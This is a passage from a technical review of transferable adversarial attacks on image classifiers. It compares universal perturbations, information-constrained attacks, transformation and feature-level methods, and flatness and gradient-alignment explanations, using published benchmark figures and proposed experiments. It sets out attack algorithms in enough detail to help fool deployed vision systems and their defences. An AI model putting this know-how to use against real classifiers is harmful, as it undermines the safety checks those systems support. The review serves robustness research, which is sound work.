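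Tramèr and colleagues also ran a gradient attack on this task, tailoring a perturbation of the same length to each image. The resulting adversarial examples transferred between the linear and quadratic classifiers more than 60% of the time, while the class-average shift fooled the two classifiers on 61% and 49% of images, respectively. The comparison is rough because the transfer rate excludes images that a model already misclassified, but it provides no evidence that making the perturbation independent of the image improved transfer.

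The shift also works on other tasks. With all ten digits and a limit of 0.3 per pixel, it reduced models to accuracies ranging from 2% for a linear model to 66% for a convolutional network. On Android apps described by 1,000 yes-or-no features, changing an average of fewer than ten features per app lowered a linear malware detector's accuracy from over 94% to 65%, and a neural network's to 72%.

### A task on which attacks do not transfer

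Tramèr and colleagues then altered the digits so that transfer failed. They changed two pixels near the centre so that their values have opposite signs in a 3 and the same sign in a 7. The product of the two pixels therefore identifies the digit perfectly. A quadratic classifier can compute this product, but a linear one cannot, so the linear classifier still uses the shape of the digit.

Both classifiers remain easy to attack, but with different perturbations. The usual gradient attack fools the linear classifier, and flipping one pixel fools the quadratic one by changing the sign of the product. (Tramèr and colleagues describe flipping both pixels, which would leave the product unchanged.) Neither attack transfers to the other classifier, and fooling both requires both perturbations at once.

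This task also tests the information constraint. To flip a pixel, the attacker has to know its current sign, which varies among images of the same digit. If both arrangements are equally common, the perturbation carries one bit about the image beyond its label. A fixed perturbation can push the pixel in only one direction, so it succeeds on half the images. It still has no effect on the linear classifier, which uses neither pixel. The constraint therefore halves the attack's success on the surrogate without increasing it on the target, because the surrogate does not use the feature that the target relies on.

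### One perturbation for every image

A universal perturbation goes further than the class-average shift, since it ignores even the label. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*, compute one as follows:

1. Start with v = 0 and a collection of images.
2. Take the next image x. If the network already labels x + v differently from x, skip it.
3. Otherwise, find the smallest extra change that moves x + v across the network's decision boundary, and add it to v.
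4. If v now exceeds the limit, replace it with the nearest perturbation within the limit.
5. Keep going through the collection until v changes the label of a chosen share of the images.

They made each perturbation from 10,000 ImageNet training images, changing each pixel value by at most 10 levels, and tested it on the 50,000 validation images. The fooling rate is the share of images whose predicted label changes, whether or not the original prediction was right. The last two columns below cover the five networks not used to make the perturbation.

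| Network used to make the perturbation | Fooling rate on that network | Average on the other five | Range on the other five |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-F | 93.7% | 50.4% | 42.1–71.8% |
| CaffeNet | 93.3% | 49.9% | 39.9–74.0% |
| GoogLeNet | 78.9% | 42.9% | 39.2–46.2% |
| VGG-16 | 78.3% | 62.4% | 55.8–73.1% |
| VGG-19 | 77.8% | 61.3% | 53.6–73.5% |
| ResNet-152 | 84.0% | 47.1% | 45.5–50.5% |

These rates are high for a pattern that does not depend on the image. The universal perturbation from GoogLeNet, an earlier network in the Inception family, changed ResNet-152's label on 45.5% of images with a limit of 10 levels, whereas Dong and colleagues' momentum attack from Inception v3 fooled ResNet-152 on 35.6% with a limit of 16. The comparison favours the universal perturbation, because Dong and colleagues used only images that every model had classified correctly, and uncertain predictions are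 easier to change.

The gap between the second and third columns matters more for IBTA. GoogLeNet's perturbation changes GoogLeNet's labels nearly twice as often as the other networks' labels, even though it carries no information about any image. It must therefore exploit some features that are specific to GoogLeNet but consistent across images. This shows that real networks have surrogate-specific features that no penalty on dependence can remove. The decomposition experiment by He and colleagues had left open whether such features exist in real networks.

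A perturbation's fooling rate on its own network is also a poor guide to how well it transfers. The perturbations computed on VGG-16 and VGG-19 have the lowest fooling rates on their own networks and the highest average rates on others. The two networks are closely related, but the averages are still 60% and 58% without their rates on each other.

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues trace universal perturbations to the geometry of the decision boundary. For many images, they found the smallest perturbation that changes the label, which points toward the nearest boundary. These directions lie mostly in a low-dimensional subspace of pixel space. On CaffeNet, a random perturbation of length 2,000 changed 10% of labels, while a random one of the same length from the span of the 100 main directions changed 38%. The algorithm's own perturbation of that length changed about 85%.

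They also noticed that a universal perturbation causes the network to assign most images to a few "dominant labels", which nobody chose in advance. A fixed pattern can apparently add something that the network recognizes as another class, whatever the photograph shows, without needing to remove the features of the image's own class.

### What the network responds to

Zhang, Benz and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding Adversarial Examples from the Mutual Influence of Images and Perturbations*, tested this idea by feeding the network the image alone, the perturbation alone and the two together. Each time they recorded the logits, the network's scores for all 1,000 classes before it turns them into probabilities. They then used the Pearson correlation to compare the logits for the sum with those for each part:

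correlation(L₁, L₂) = cov(L₁, L₂) / (σ₁ · σ₂),

where cov is the covariance of the two lists of scores across classes and each σ is a standard deviation. A value of 1 means that the scores rise and fall together exactly, and 0 means no linear relation. If the sum's logits follow the perturbation's and not the image's, the perturbation dominates.

To check the measure, they took 1,000 pairs of ordinary photographs and added the two photographs in each pair together. VGG-19 gave the sum the same label as one of the two photographs in 445 cases, and in 96% of those the label matched the photograph with the higher correlation.

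Zhang and colleagues added a universal perturbation, built to produce the label "sea lion", to a photograph. The logits for the sum followed the perturbation's logits and had almost no correlation with the image's. The image had about as much influence as random noise normally has on a photograph. An untargeted universal perturbation also influenced the sum's logits more than the image did, but less strongly. With an image-specific PGD perturbation, the sum's logits followed the image more closely than the perturbation, although the network still got the label wrong. Zhang and colleagues conclude that universal perturbations contain features of their own, whereas an image-specific perturbation forms features only in combination with its image. The main text reports results for one photograph and one network, and a supplement gives further cases.

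This need not conflict with the relabelling experiments, in which networks learned useful features from image-specific perturbations. Ilyas and colleagues trained the networks on images with the perturbations added, so the networks could also have learned features that exist only when image and perturbation are combined.

The result supports one step in Qi and colleagues' argument, that a perturbation with no access to incidental detail must act on class features. A targeted universal perturbation does seem to contain the target class. *Comparative Evaluation of Recent Universal Adversarial Perturbations in Image Classification* (2023) likewise reports fine patterns associated with the target class, mostly near the borders of the perturbation. The step from class features to shared features still needs support, because Zhang and colleagues measured the response of the network they attacked,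 and the universal perturbations in the table above lose much of their effect on other networks.

If images are only background noise to the perturbation, it should hardly matter which images the attacker uses to compute it. Zhang and colleagues therefore made targeted universal perturbations from unrelated photographs, and report that these perturbations worked about as well as those made from the original training data.

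### Universality within a single image

Computing a universal perturbation normally requires a large collection of images. Wei, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Enhancing the Self-Universality for Transferable Targeted Attacks*, seek a similar effect using a single image. Their attack, SU, optimizes a perturbation to work both on the whole image and on random crops of it.

A comparison of two targeted attacks on DenseNet-121 led them to it. One was plain I-FGSM, and the other combined momentum, random resizing and gradient smoothing. They added the perturbation made for each image to all the other images and counted how many were then classified as the target class. The combined attack scored higher for every perturbation, and earlier work had shown that it also transfers better. Because the two attacks differ in three ways, this is weak evidence that universality causes transfer, but it is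 enough to motivate an experiment.

At each step, SU cuts out a random piece covering a tenth of the image's area, enlarges it to full size and adds the current perturbation to both versions. It then lowers

J(x + ε, y*) + J(x′ + ε, y*) − λ · cos( h(x + ε), h(x′ + ε) ),

where x′ is the enlarged crop, y* is the target label and h is the output of one of the surrogate's middle layers. The cosine is highest when the two versions produce features in the same direction. That can happen only if the perturbation, which is all that they are sure to have in common, dominates what the surrogate detects.

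SU closely resembles IBTA, but its second version of the image is a crop instead of a noisy copy, and its agreement term compares features instead of output probabilities. Wei and colleagues also tested the second version without the agreement term, an experiment that is missing for IBTA. Averaged over four surrogates, the targeted transfer rate was 9.8% for the baseline, 10.9% with crops alone and 15.6% with crops and the agreement term. So an agreement term can add more to the transfer rate than the second version does, at least when the term compares features and the two versions differ greatly.

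The next table gives Wei and colleagues' results with ResNet-50 as the surrogate, averaged over DenseNet-121, VGG-16 and Inception v3. The logit loss raises the target class's score directly, which avoids the tiny gradients that cross-entropy produces once the surrogate is confident.

| Attack | 20 steps | 100 steps | 300 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 16.1% | 23.6% | 25.9% |
| Cross-entropy with SU | 3.1% | 17.5% | 36.6% |
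| Logit loss | 18.6% | 42.2% | 48.1% |
| Logit loss with SU | 14.1% | 42.7% | 51.3% |

At 300 steps, SU gains 10.7 points over the baseline with cross-entropy but only 3.2 with the stronger logit loss. SU also processes two images per step, so 100 steps take about as much compute as 200 baseline steps. With the logit loss, SU reaches 42.7% after 100 steps, and the baseline nearly matches this in the same number of steps. With cross-entropy, SU is behind the baseline at 100 steps. The cross-entropy gain at 300 steps is probably real, because the baseline has almost stopped improving by then. With the logit loss, a longer baseline run might close much of the gap.

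SU did far worse in the 2026 benchmark by Wang and colleagues, where it averaged 10.8%. That average includes 100% on the ResNet-50 used as the surrogate. On the other twelve models, SU averaged 3.4%.

Part of the difference comes from the choice of targets. The benchmark includes vision transformers and five defences, and SU averaged only 0.7% against the defences. But two targets appear in both studies, and both used ResNet-50 as the surrogate, 300 steps and a limit of 16 levels:

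| Target | Wei and colleagues, cross-entropy without SU | The same with SU | SU in the benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 29.4% | 45.4% | 6.2% |
| Inception v3 | 4.1% | 10.1% | 2.8% |

SU scores lower in the benchmark than Wei and colleagues' baseline did without it, so something else in the set-up must differ, most likely the attack to which SU is added. Wei and colleagues added SU to momentum, random resizing and gradient smoothing, whereas the benchmark by default adds input transformations to momentum alone. Peng, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Transferability of Targeted Adversarial Examples*, found that random resizing raised the average success of targeted attacks using momentum and smoothing from 0.8% to 22.4% over fourteen targets. The surrogates may also differ, because "ResNet-50" now comes with more than one set of trained weights. Wang and colleagues recommend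 the newer set, which was trained with stronger data augmentation.

Wang and colleagues think SU overfits to the surrogate's own features because the attack succeeds 100% of the time on the surrogate but rarely on other models. That may be true of the attack as they ran it, but they did not compare it with the same attack without SU, so we can't tell whether SU slightly improved a weak attack or made it worse. The low rates on other models are better evidence that SU needs to be combined with other transformations than that universality fails to improve transfer.

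### Fixed and image-specific perturbations compared

Peng and colleagues provide the most useful direct comparison of image-specific and universal targeted attacks. They ran both on the same images, with ten target classes and ResNet-50 as the surrogate. The universal attack, DFA, learned one perturbation per target class from 50,000 other ImageNet photographs. The image-specific attack used momentum with smoothing. They ran both attacks with and without BSR, a transformation that cuts the image into blocks and randomly shuffles and rotates them at every step. Each column averages results over five models.

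| Attack | Convolutional networks | Vision transformers | Robust networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image-specific | 2.5% | 1.1% | 8.7% |
| Universal | 14.4% | 2.2% | 16.9% |
| Image-specific with BSR | 75.9% | 47.8% | 50.6% |
| Universal with BSR | 34.5% | 7.1% | 20.3% |

The image-specific attacks could change each pixel value by at most 16 levels. If the universal ones had the same limit, removing all dependence on the image helps a weaker attack transfer but hinders a stronger one. Without BSR, the universal perturbation transfers to convolutional networks almost six times as often as the image-specific ones. With BSR, it transfers less than half as often to convolutional networks and less than a sixth as often to vision transformers.

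This may be because BSR and a large collection of images both stop the attack from relying on one exact arrangement of pixels. With BSR already in use, a single perturbation for all images brings little further benefit and prevents the attacker from adapting to what each image shows.

An attack may need to adapt to each image even when it exploits features that the models share. In the earlier linear example, the constraint helped because only the surrogate's private feature changed sign with the background. Suppose instead that only the shared feature changes sign. The surrogate computes c(x)s + u and the target c(x)s + v, where c(x) is +1 on dark backgrounds and −1 on light ones, and the two are equally common. Each term contributes 1 to the margin, so both margins start at 2. With a perturbation of length 3, the best image-specific attack on class +1 changes (s, u, v) by (−2.12c(x), −2.12,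 0). It lowers the surrogate's margin by 4.24 and the target's by 2.12, which is just enough to fool the target. For a fixed perturbation, changing s has no effect on average, so the best one changes only u and leaves the target's margin at 2. Real networks may well share such features. To weaken an outline that several networks recognise on any background, an attacker must know which side of it is lighter.

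A penalty on dependence thus removes everything in the perturbation that varies with the image, whether it is shared between models or private to the surrogate. Whether this helps transfer depends on how much of the varying part is private. For a plain iterative attack, most of it seems to be. For an attack with strong transformations, more of it is shared than private, and making the perturbation completely independent of the image reduces transfer.

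Perturbations seem to transfer best when they are partly independent of the image. Peng and colleagues found that widening the range of random scaling beyond the usual settings raised targeted transfer further, so optimizing a perturbation over more varied copies of one image can keep helping even though the perturbation remains specific to that image. Wei and colleagues got better results from smaller crops, which differ more from the whole image. But when they replaced the crops with pure random noise, transfer from DenseNet-121 to ResNet-50 fell from 39.4% to 3.1%, so whatever takes the place of the crops apparently has to retain something of a real image.

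Transformations do more than reduce dependence, so these results do not establish how much dependence is best. An experimenter could vary it directly by changing how many images share a perturbation. They could divide 1,024 images at random into equal groups and compute one perturbation per group, using the same target class, transformation, limit and number of steps for every group. If the groups' perturbations all differ, each perturbation carries log₂(number of groups) bits of information about which image it belongs to. That is 10 bits with one image per group, 5 bits with 32 images per group and 0 bits with a single group. Qi and colleagues' argument in its simplest form predicts that transfer rises as this information falls, until it reaches zero. Peng and colleagues' results suggest that, with BSR, transfer would peak before the information reaches zero.

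## Other attacks and other explanations for better transfer

Many attacks improve transfer without an information constraint, including BSR, the block-shuffling transformation that helped image-specific attacks so much in Peng and colleagues' comparison. Several improve on the momentum attack by far more than IBTA does. Researchers have attributed such gains to flat regions of the loss, weak interactions between pixels and gradients that point the same way in different models. Any of these could also explain why IBTA works.

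### A common benchmark

The benchmark that Wang and colleagues published in February 2026 covers more than a hundred attacks in six categories, though not IBTA. They compared the attacks in each category on the same 1,000 ImageNet photographs, in most tests with a ResNet-50 as the surrogate. They tried the perturbed images on thirteen models:

- four convolutional networks: the ResNet-50 itself, VGG-16, MobileNet-v2 and Inception v3;
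- four transformers: ViT, PiT, Visformer and Swin;
- five defences: an adversarially trained network, a classifier that adds random noise to its input (randomized smoothing), and three methods that try to remove the perturbation before classification (HGD, NRP and DiffPure).

The published averages include the surrogate, on which nearly every attack succeeds. An attack that always fooled the surrogate and never fooled any other model would still average 7.7%. The third column below excludes the surrogate.

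| Attack | Published average | Average of the twelve other models | ViT | Adversarially trained network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Momentum alone (MI-FGSM) | 38.3% | 33.1% | 14.5% | 40.6% |
| DIM | 49.6% | 45.6% | 27.5% | 41.4% |
| SIA | 71.1% | 68.8% | 50.0% | 44.0% |
| OPS | 91.2% | 90.4% | 90.6% | 60.9% |
| FIA | 38.6% | 36.2% | 12.6% | 41.1% |
| BFA | 71.6% | 68.9% | 52.7% | 44.6% |
| PGN | 70.6% | 68.2% | 50.1% | 49.0% |
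| MEF | 77.5% | 75.7% | 68.4% | 47.6% |

For FIA and BFA the published averages don't quite match the thirteen individual results, which average 41.0% and 71.1%.

Some newer attacks did worse than older ones. With the surrogate included, VMI-FGSM (2021) averaged 52.7%, while AI-FGTM (2022) averaged 36.3% and AdaMSI-FGM (2024) 39.9%. Among attacks that transform the image, DEM (2020) reached 68.1% and MaskBlock (2025) 41.8%. Wang and colleagues blame unfair comparisons, in which researchers leave out strong baselines or compare a transformation attack only with attacks that don't transform the image. Qi and colleagues did add IBTA to transformation attacks, but these included DIM and TIM, which are several years older than SIA and MEF, so their gains don't show whether IBTA would improve a current attack.

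The benchmark limits untargeted attacks to ten steps but doesn't limit the computation within each step. An attack that averages over 20 copies of the image computes 200 gradients, while the momentum attack computes ten. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that many recent attacks improve transfer by computing more gradients, and they ask researchers to report how much computation they use. Until researchers do, a high score may be due to a good idea, more computation or both.

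### Averaging gradients over transformed images

DIM, SIA and OPS feed the surrogate transformed copies of the perturbed image. When an attack uses N copies per step, it moves along their average gradient:

ḡ = (1/N) · Σ ∇J(Tᵢ(x + ε), y),

where each Tᵢ is a randomly chosen transformation. The average keeps what the gradients have in common. Suppose each copy's gradient consists of a common part of length 1 and a part of length 3 that points in an unrelated direction for every copy. The cosine of the angle between one such gradient and the common part is 1/√(1 + 9) ≈ 0.32. With 20 copies, the squared length of the varying part falls from 9 to 9/20, and the cosine rises to 1/√(1 + 9/20) ≈ 0.83.

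DIM resizes the whole image, while SIA cuts it into blocks and transforms each block differently. This varies the copies more while keeping the image's layout. OPS combines many transformations with random perturbations of the image, and is the only attack in the table that does much better than momentum alone on the adversarially trained network.

The same approach works for targeted attacks. L2T, which learns at each step which transformations to combine, averaged 53.0% on the twelve other models, compared with 36.4% for Everywhere Attack, the best transformation attack built for targeted use.

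Averaging cancels only what changes under the transformations. If only the surrogate uses a feature, and that feature survives resizing and rotation, it will still affect every copy's gradient. Liu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Adversarial Transferability via Component-Wise Transformation*, suggest another way transformations can help. They applied Grad-CAM, which marks the image regions that contribute most to a prediction, to several networks that gave a photograph of a snake the same label. ResNet-18 relied on the belly, and the Swin transformer on the head and tail. They argue that a perturbation transfers better if it covers the regions used by all models. Their attack therefore enlarges separate blocks of the image and rotates some of them, so that the surrogate has to rely on different parts of the object in different copies.

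Liu, Peng and colleagues try to add features that the surrogate would normally neglect, whereas IBTA is meant to remove features that only the surrogate uses. Adding features could help with the multi-view problem, in which one network identifies cars by their headlights and another by their wheels, but only if the surrogate has learned something about wheels that shows once the headlights are less prominent. In the earlier linear example, the surrogate s + 2u does not respond to v at all, so no transformation could show the attacker that the target uses v.

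### Weighting the surrogate's internal features

FIA and BFA attack a middle layer of the surrogate instead of its output. If hₖ is the activation of feature k in that layer, FIA looks for the perturbation that minimises

Σ wₖ · hₖ(x + ε), summed over all features k.

FIA masks random parts of the image several times, computes the gradient of the correct class's score with respect to each feature, and averages the gradients to get that feature's weight. The attack then weakens features with positive weights, which support the correct class, and strengthens features with negative weights, which count against it. Suppose four masked copies give gradients of 2.0, 1.8, 2.2 and 2.0 for one feature, and 5, −4, 3 and −4 for another. Their weights are 2 and 0, so FIA concentrates on the first feature, whose influence varies little with what the mask hides.

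BFA computes its weights from the partly attacked images that I-FGSM produces at intermediate steps, and its loss treats positive and negative weights separately. According to Wang and colleagues, this suppresses features that only the surrogate relies on. A plausible reason is that I-FGSM overfits the surrogate and attacks those features first, so the gradients at later images show which other features support the class. On the twelve other models, FIA averaged 36.2% and BFA 68.9%. RPA, which keeps FIA's loss but masks patches of various sizes, reached 57.3%. So the choice of weights matters more than the decision to attack a middle layer.

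Transfer also depends on which layer of the surrogate the attack targets. In *Transferable Perturbations of Deep Feature Distributions*, Inkawhich, Liang and colleagues (2020) trained a small classifier for each class at each of several intermediate layers of a surrogate, to estimate the probability that the layer's features came from an image of that class. Their targeted attack raises this probability for the target class at one layer while pushing the features away from their original values. It transferred best from a layer partway through the network, and the best layer for a given surrogate was the same whichever network they attacked. With ResNet-50 as the surrogate, the attack made DenseNet-121 predict a randomly chosen target class for 24.3% of images, compared with 2.9% for a targeted momentum attack.

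Inkawhich and colleagues propose that the peak is where features stop being general to the task and become specific to the model. Earlier layers have not yet formed features for the classes, and later layers adapt those features to the network's own output. If so, comparing features at a middle layer, as the self-universality attack does, measures agreement better than comparing output probabilities, as IBTA does.

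Wang and colleagues' results do not support their conclusion that targeted attacks on intermediate features consistently beat attacks on the final scores. On the twelve models other than the surrogate, an attack with the logit loss had an average success rate of 11.2%, while FFT, which fine-tunes the perturbation in a middle layer, averaged 6.3%. The published averages are closer, at 14.8% and 13.3%, because they include the surrogate, which FFT fools far more often. CFM, another feature attack, did much better, at 32.4%. It mixes the features of the perturbed image with those of unrelated clean images, so it resembles a transformation attack inside the network.

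### Scores under a stricter protocol

Most of the scores above come from untargeted attacks with a limit of 16/255. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, from July 2026, argues that this protocol can overstate transfer, because a change of that size may damage the image enough to confuse many models even if they share no particular weakness. The paper therefore repeats several attacks with a limit of 4/255 and with chosen target labels. It uses 500 photographs that every model classifies correctly before the attack, with an ordinary ResNet-50 as the surrogate and a ConvNeXt and two transformers as the target models.

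| Attack | Untargeted, 16/255 | Untargeted, 4/255 | Targeted, 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 6.2% | 2.8% | 0.0% |
| BFA | 51.4% | 6.9% | 0.6% |
| MEF | 49.4% | 8.6% | 1.6% |
| OPS | 71.9% | 14.3% | 11.7% |

Even the figures in the first column are lower than the benchmark's. OPS fooled the vision transformer 65.0% of the time here and 90.6% in the benchmark, while MEF fooled it 33.8% of the time here and 68.4% in the benchmark. Both studies ran the attacks for ten steps from a ResNet-50 with the same code library. However, the benchmark counts images that the target misclassified before the attack, and the trained weights may also differ.

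The choice of surrogate also affects the result. Plain PGD from an adversarially trained Swin transformer fooled ordinary networks 78.5% of the time at a perturbation limit of 16/255, more often than OPS did from the ordinary ResNet-50. According to the paper, this suggests that high success at that limit need not come from a direction that all the models are sensitive to.

That conclusion is only partly convincing. At the same limit, PGD from the ordinary ResNet-50 fooled just 6.2%, so a large change is not enough, and its content must matter. A perturbation from a robust network may succeed because it alters features that the targets share. The fall in success at 4/255 also has another explanation, since weak attacks in Crawford and colleagues' tests mostly exploited bugs instead of shared features. So a low rate at 4/255 is compatible with real transfer at 16/255.

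Still, in the stricter tests, BFA and MEF seem to make other models err without steering them toward a particular label, while OPS can sometimes impose a chosen one. The usual test does not show this difference. For IBTA, the targeted gain of about six points with DIM is therefore more informative than the untargeted gain of three points with MIM. It is not known whether either gain would hold at 4/255.

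### Flat regions of the loss

PGN and MEF look for a perturbed image around which the surrogate's loss is high everywhere, not just at one point. The usual justification treats the target as a slightly displaced copy of the surrogate. Suppose the target's loss at any image z is the surrogate's loss at z + d, where d is a small shift. At a peak of the surrogate's loss with height P and curvature C in the direction of the shift, the target's loss is then about

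P − ½ · C · ‖d‖².

With a shift of length 1, a sharp peak of height 5 and curvature 8 gives the target a loss of 1, while a flatter peak of height 4 and curvature 0.5 gives it a loss of 3.75. The flatter peak is therefore much better for fooling the target, even though it is worse for fooling the surrogate.

Attacks search for flat peaks in two main ways. RAP maximises the lowest loss in a small neighbourhood:

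maximise over ε the minimum over small n of J(x + ε + n, y).

MEF has a similar aim and estimates the worst point by sampling the neighbourhood. Other attacks, including GNP, subtract a penalty λ‖g‖, where g is the gradient of the loss. The gradient of that penalty involves second derivatives, which are expensive to compute, so these attacks estimate it from the difference between two nearby gradients. Let z be the perturbed image, ĝ the gradient scaled to length 1, and h a small distance. Stepping back a distance h against the gradient gives the search direction

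(1 − λ/h) · g(z) + (λ/h) · g(z − hĝ).

When λ is less than h, this is a weighted average of the gradients at two neighbouring points. So an attack designed to find flat regions can do almost the same thing as one that averages gradients over neighbouring points.

The two are hard to separate using the benchmark. On the twelve other models, GNP averaged 38.9%, RAP 49.8%, PGN 68.2% and MEF 75.7%. Although all four seek flat regions, their gains over momentum range from 6 to 43 points. GRA, which averages gradients in the neighbourhood and damps changes of sign, reached 65.4% without an explicit flatness term. The benchmark does not measure how flat the loss is at the final images, so it cannot show that the better attacks found flatter regions.

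Flatness alone cannot guarantee transfer, even in theory. The target's loss equals the surrogate's loss plus the difference between the two. Flatness limits how much the surrogate's loss changes nearby, but it doesn't limit that difference. A guarantee also needs an assumption about how similar the models are, such as the small shift above.

In the linear example, the surrogate s + 2u has two candidate perturbations. One lowers its margin to −4.71 and does not transfer, while the other lowers it to −1 and does. With the loss ln(1 + e⁻ᵐ), where m is the margin, the lowest loss within a distance of 0.5 is 3.62 around the first perturbed image and 0.64 around the second. An attack that maximises the lowest nearby loss therefore produces the perturbation that does not transfer. The result is the same when the surrogate uses u differently on light and dark backgrounds, although a constraint on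 information would have helped in that case.

Models differ in their weights, so an attack could test its perturbation against changes to the weights instead of the pixels. BMAT, the attack by Liu, Guo and Gao, changes the weights to make the network resist the starting perturbation, with a term that keeps it accurate on the clean image. The perturbation must still raise the loss after these changes. AWT, which also adjusts the surrogate during the attack, averaged 72.4% on the benchmark's twelve other models. Small weight changes still start from a single trained network, so they may not produce the features that a different architecture would learn.

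### Interactions between pixels

In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting and Boosting Adversarial Transferability*, Wang, Ren and colleagues (2020) study how the parts of a perturbation work together. For a set S of pixel values, let v(S) be the highest score of any wrong class minus the score of the correct class when the attacker changes only the values in S. The interaction between two values is the effect of changing both minus the sum of the effects of changing each alone. They define it with Shapley values, which game theory uses to divide a joint reward among players by averaging each player's contribution over the groups it could join.

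Suppose there are only two pixel values, and v is −2 when neither changes, −1 when only one changes, and +1 when both change. Each change alone adds 1 to v, which isn't enough to fool the network. Together they add 3, so their interaction is 3 − 1 − 1 = 1.

For a whole image, computing every pair would be impractical, but Wang, Ren and colleagues show that the average over all pairs has a simple form:

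average interaction = (1/(n − 1)) · average over i of [ v(all) − v(all except i) − v(only i) + v(none) ],

where n is the number of pixel values. They measured it for attacks between ResNets and DenseNets on ImageNet. To get perturbations with different interactions, they varied the attack's penalty on perturbation size, but stopped every attack at the same overall length. In every pair of networks, perturbations with larger interactions transferred less well.

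They interpret cooperation between pixels as a sign of overfitting. If a perturbation works only because many pixel changes form one exact pattern, a target model that does not respond to that pattern will be unaffected. They also prove that iterative attacks produce larger average interactions than single-step ones, and that averaging over Gaussian noise reduces these interactions. They prove that momentum reduces them too, though for a modified version that averages past gradients equally instead of adding them up.

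This account overlaps with flatness. If v has a second-order expansion with second derivatives Hᵢⱼ, the interaction between pixel values i and j is exactly εᵢHᵢⱼεⱼ. Interactions therefore measure the part of the curvature along the perturbation that comes from pairs of different pixels. They have the same limitation as flatness. A linear classifier's scores have no curvature, so every perturbation in the linear example has zero interaction, whether it transfers or not.

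A correlation between interactions and transfer also doesn't prove that reducing interactions improves transfer. Wang, Ren and colleagues tested this with an attack that penalises interactions, and report a significant improvement. In the later benchmark, their attack averaged 33.3% on the twelve other models, compared with 33.1% for momentum alone. Momentum may already have removed most of the interactions that hurt transfer, so that a further penalty has little effect. But transformations and feature weights added more than 30 points to the same momentum attack, so interactions cannot be the main limit on its transfer.

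### Gradient alignment

A more direct account compares the gradients of the two models. For a small perturbation, the target's loss rises by the product gₜ · ε, where gₜ is the target's gradient. If the attacker moves a distance r along the surrogate's gradient gₛ, the rise is

r · ‖gₜ‖ · cos(gₛ, gₜ).

An attacker with access to the target could lower its margin by r‖gₜ‖, so the cosine is the share of that reduction that transfers. In the linear example, the surrogate's weights for the three patterns are (1, 2, 0) and the target's are (1, 0, 2), which gives a cosine of 1/5. The best perturbation of length 3 against the target would lower its margin by 6.71. The surrogate's perturbation of the same length lowers it by a fifth of that, 1.34.

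For real images, a cosine that looks negligible can still matter. Two random directions in a space of 150,528 pixel values typically have a cosine with a magnitude of about 0.003, so a cosine of 0.05 between two networks would be far above chance. This may partly explain why ordinary networks can show near-zero similarity but still share some adversarial examples.

Demontis and colleagues (2019) consider the variance of the surrogate's loss as well as gradient alignment. If the loss at an image would change a lot if the surrogate were retrained, the attacker may be moving toward a local maximum that exists only in this copy. The decomposition by He and colleagues fits this condition, because a perturbation computed on nine networks transferred better than one computed on a single network.

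Some attacks change the surrogate to improve alignment. Model Alignment fine-tunes the surrogate until its predictions agree with those of a second, independently trained network. This attack averaged 63.6% on the twelve other models. DRA fine-tunes the surrogate so that its gradients follow the distribution of images within each class. DRA averaged 85.8%, including 70.8% on the adversarially trained network, higher than any attack in the table above. These gains support the account, although fine-tuning may change more than the direction of a network's gradients.

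Alignment explains when a small perturbation will transfer, but not why two models have similar gradients. Shared features are one possible reason. Alignment can also be compatible with the information account. When the surrogate is s + 2c(x)u, with c(x) set by the background, its gradient for any single image has a cosine of 1/5 with the target's. Averaging the gradient over equally common light and dark backgrounds cancels the u part and raises the cosine to 1/√5 ≈ 0.45. In this example, making the perturbation independent of the background improves transfer by improving alignment.

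### Rival explanations for IBTA's gains

Flatness explains IBTA's gains at least as well as reduced information does. The KL term penalises local changes in the surrogate's output, much as flatness-seeking attacks do. The attack on the noisy copy resembles noise averaging, which should also reduce interactions between pixels. Either effect could explain the gains even if the perturbation contained no less information about the image.

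IBTA differs somewhat from a flatness attack, however. In the earlier two-class approximation, where p is the probability of the correct class and v is the gradient of the margin, IBTA's penalty is proportional to p(1 − p)‖v‖², while the squared gradient norm of the untargeted loss is (1 − p)²‖v‖². Once the attack has lowered p to 0.01, these are 0.0099‖v‖² and 0.98‖v‖². IBTA's penalty has then almost vanished, but a gradient-norm penalty still pushes the image towards a region where the scores change slowly. IBTA may therefore be a weak way to find flat regions, which would fit its modest gains.

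The decline in transfer at high values of λ doesn't distinguish the two explanations, since both allow for a penalty that is too heavy.

An experiment could vary flatness and dependence on the image separately by adding a control for flatness to the grouping test described earlier. The experimenter would compute one perturbation for each image in some runs, and one for each group of 32 images of the same class in others. Sharing a perturbation makes it depend less on the image but probably also flattens the loss, because it averages gradients over many images. The experimenter would therefore add a gradient-norm penalty and tune it until the loss was equally flat around individual and shared perturbations, as measured by how far the surrogate's loss falls under random noise of a fixed strength. All runs would need the same number of gradient computations, the same average change per pixel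 and the same average margin on the surrogate.

| Comparison | Prediction if information matters | Prediction if flatness matters |
|---|---|---|
| Individual or shared perturbations, equally flat | Shared ones transfer better | No difference |
| Flatter or sharper perturbations, equally shared | No difference | Flatter ones transfer better |

If both effects appear, comparing their sizes would show which matters more. The experimenter could also compute the cosine between each perturbation and the targets' gradients to check whether alignment improves along with transfer in both cases.

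The experimenter would also run IBTA on individual images, with and without its KL term, then add each perturbation to other photographs of the same class and measure how much of its effect on the surrogate remains. This would test whether the KL term makes perturbations less specific to their images. If the term improved transfer and flatness but left perturbations just as specific, flatness would be the better explanation. Running the whole experiment with targeted attacks at 16/255 and untargeted ones at 4/255, on images that every target model classifies correctly, would answer the objections to the usual protocol. Success rates at those settings are low, so the experiment would need far more than 500 images to detect a gain of a few percentage points.
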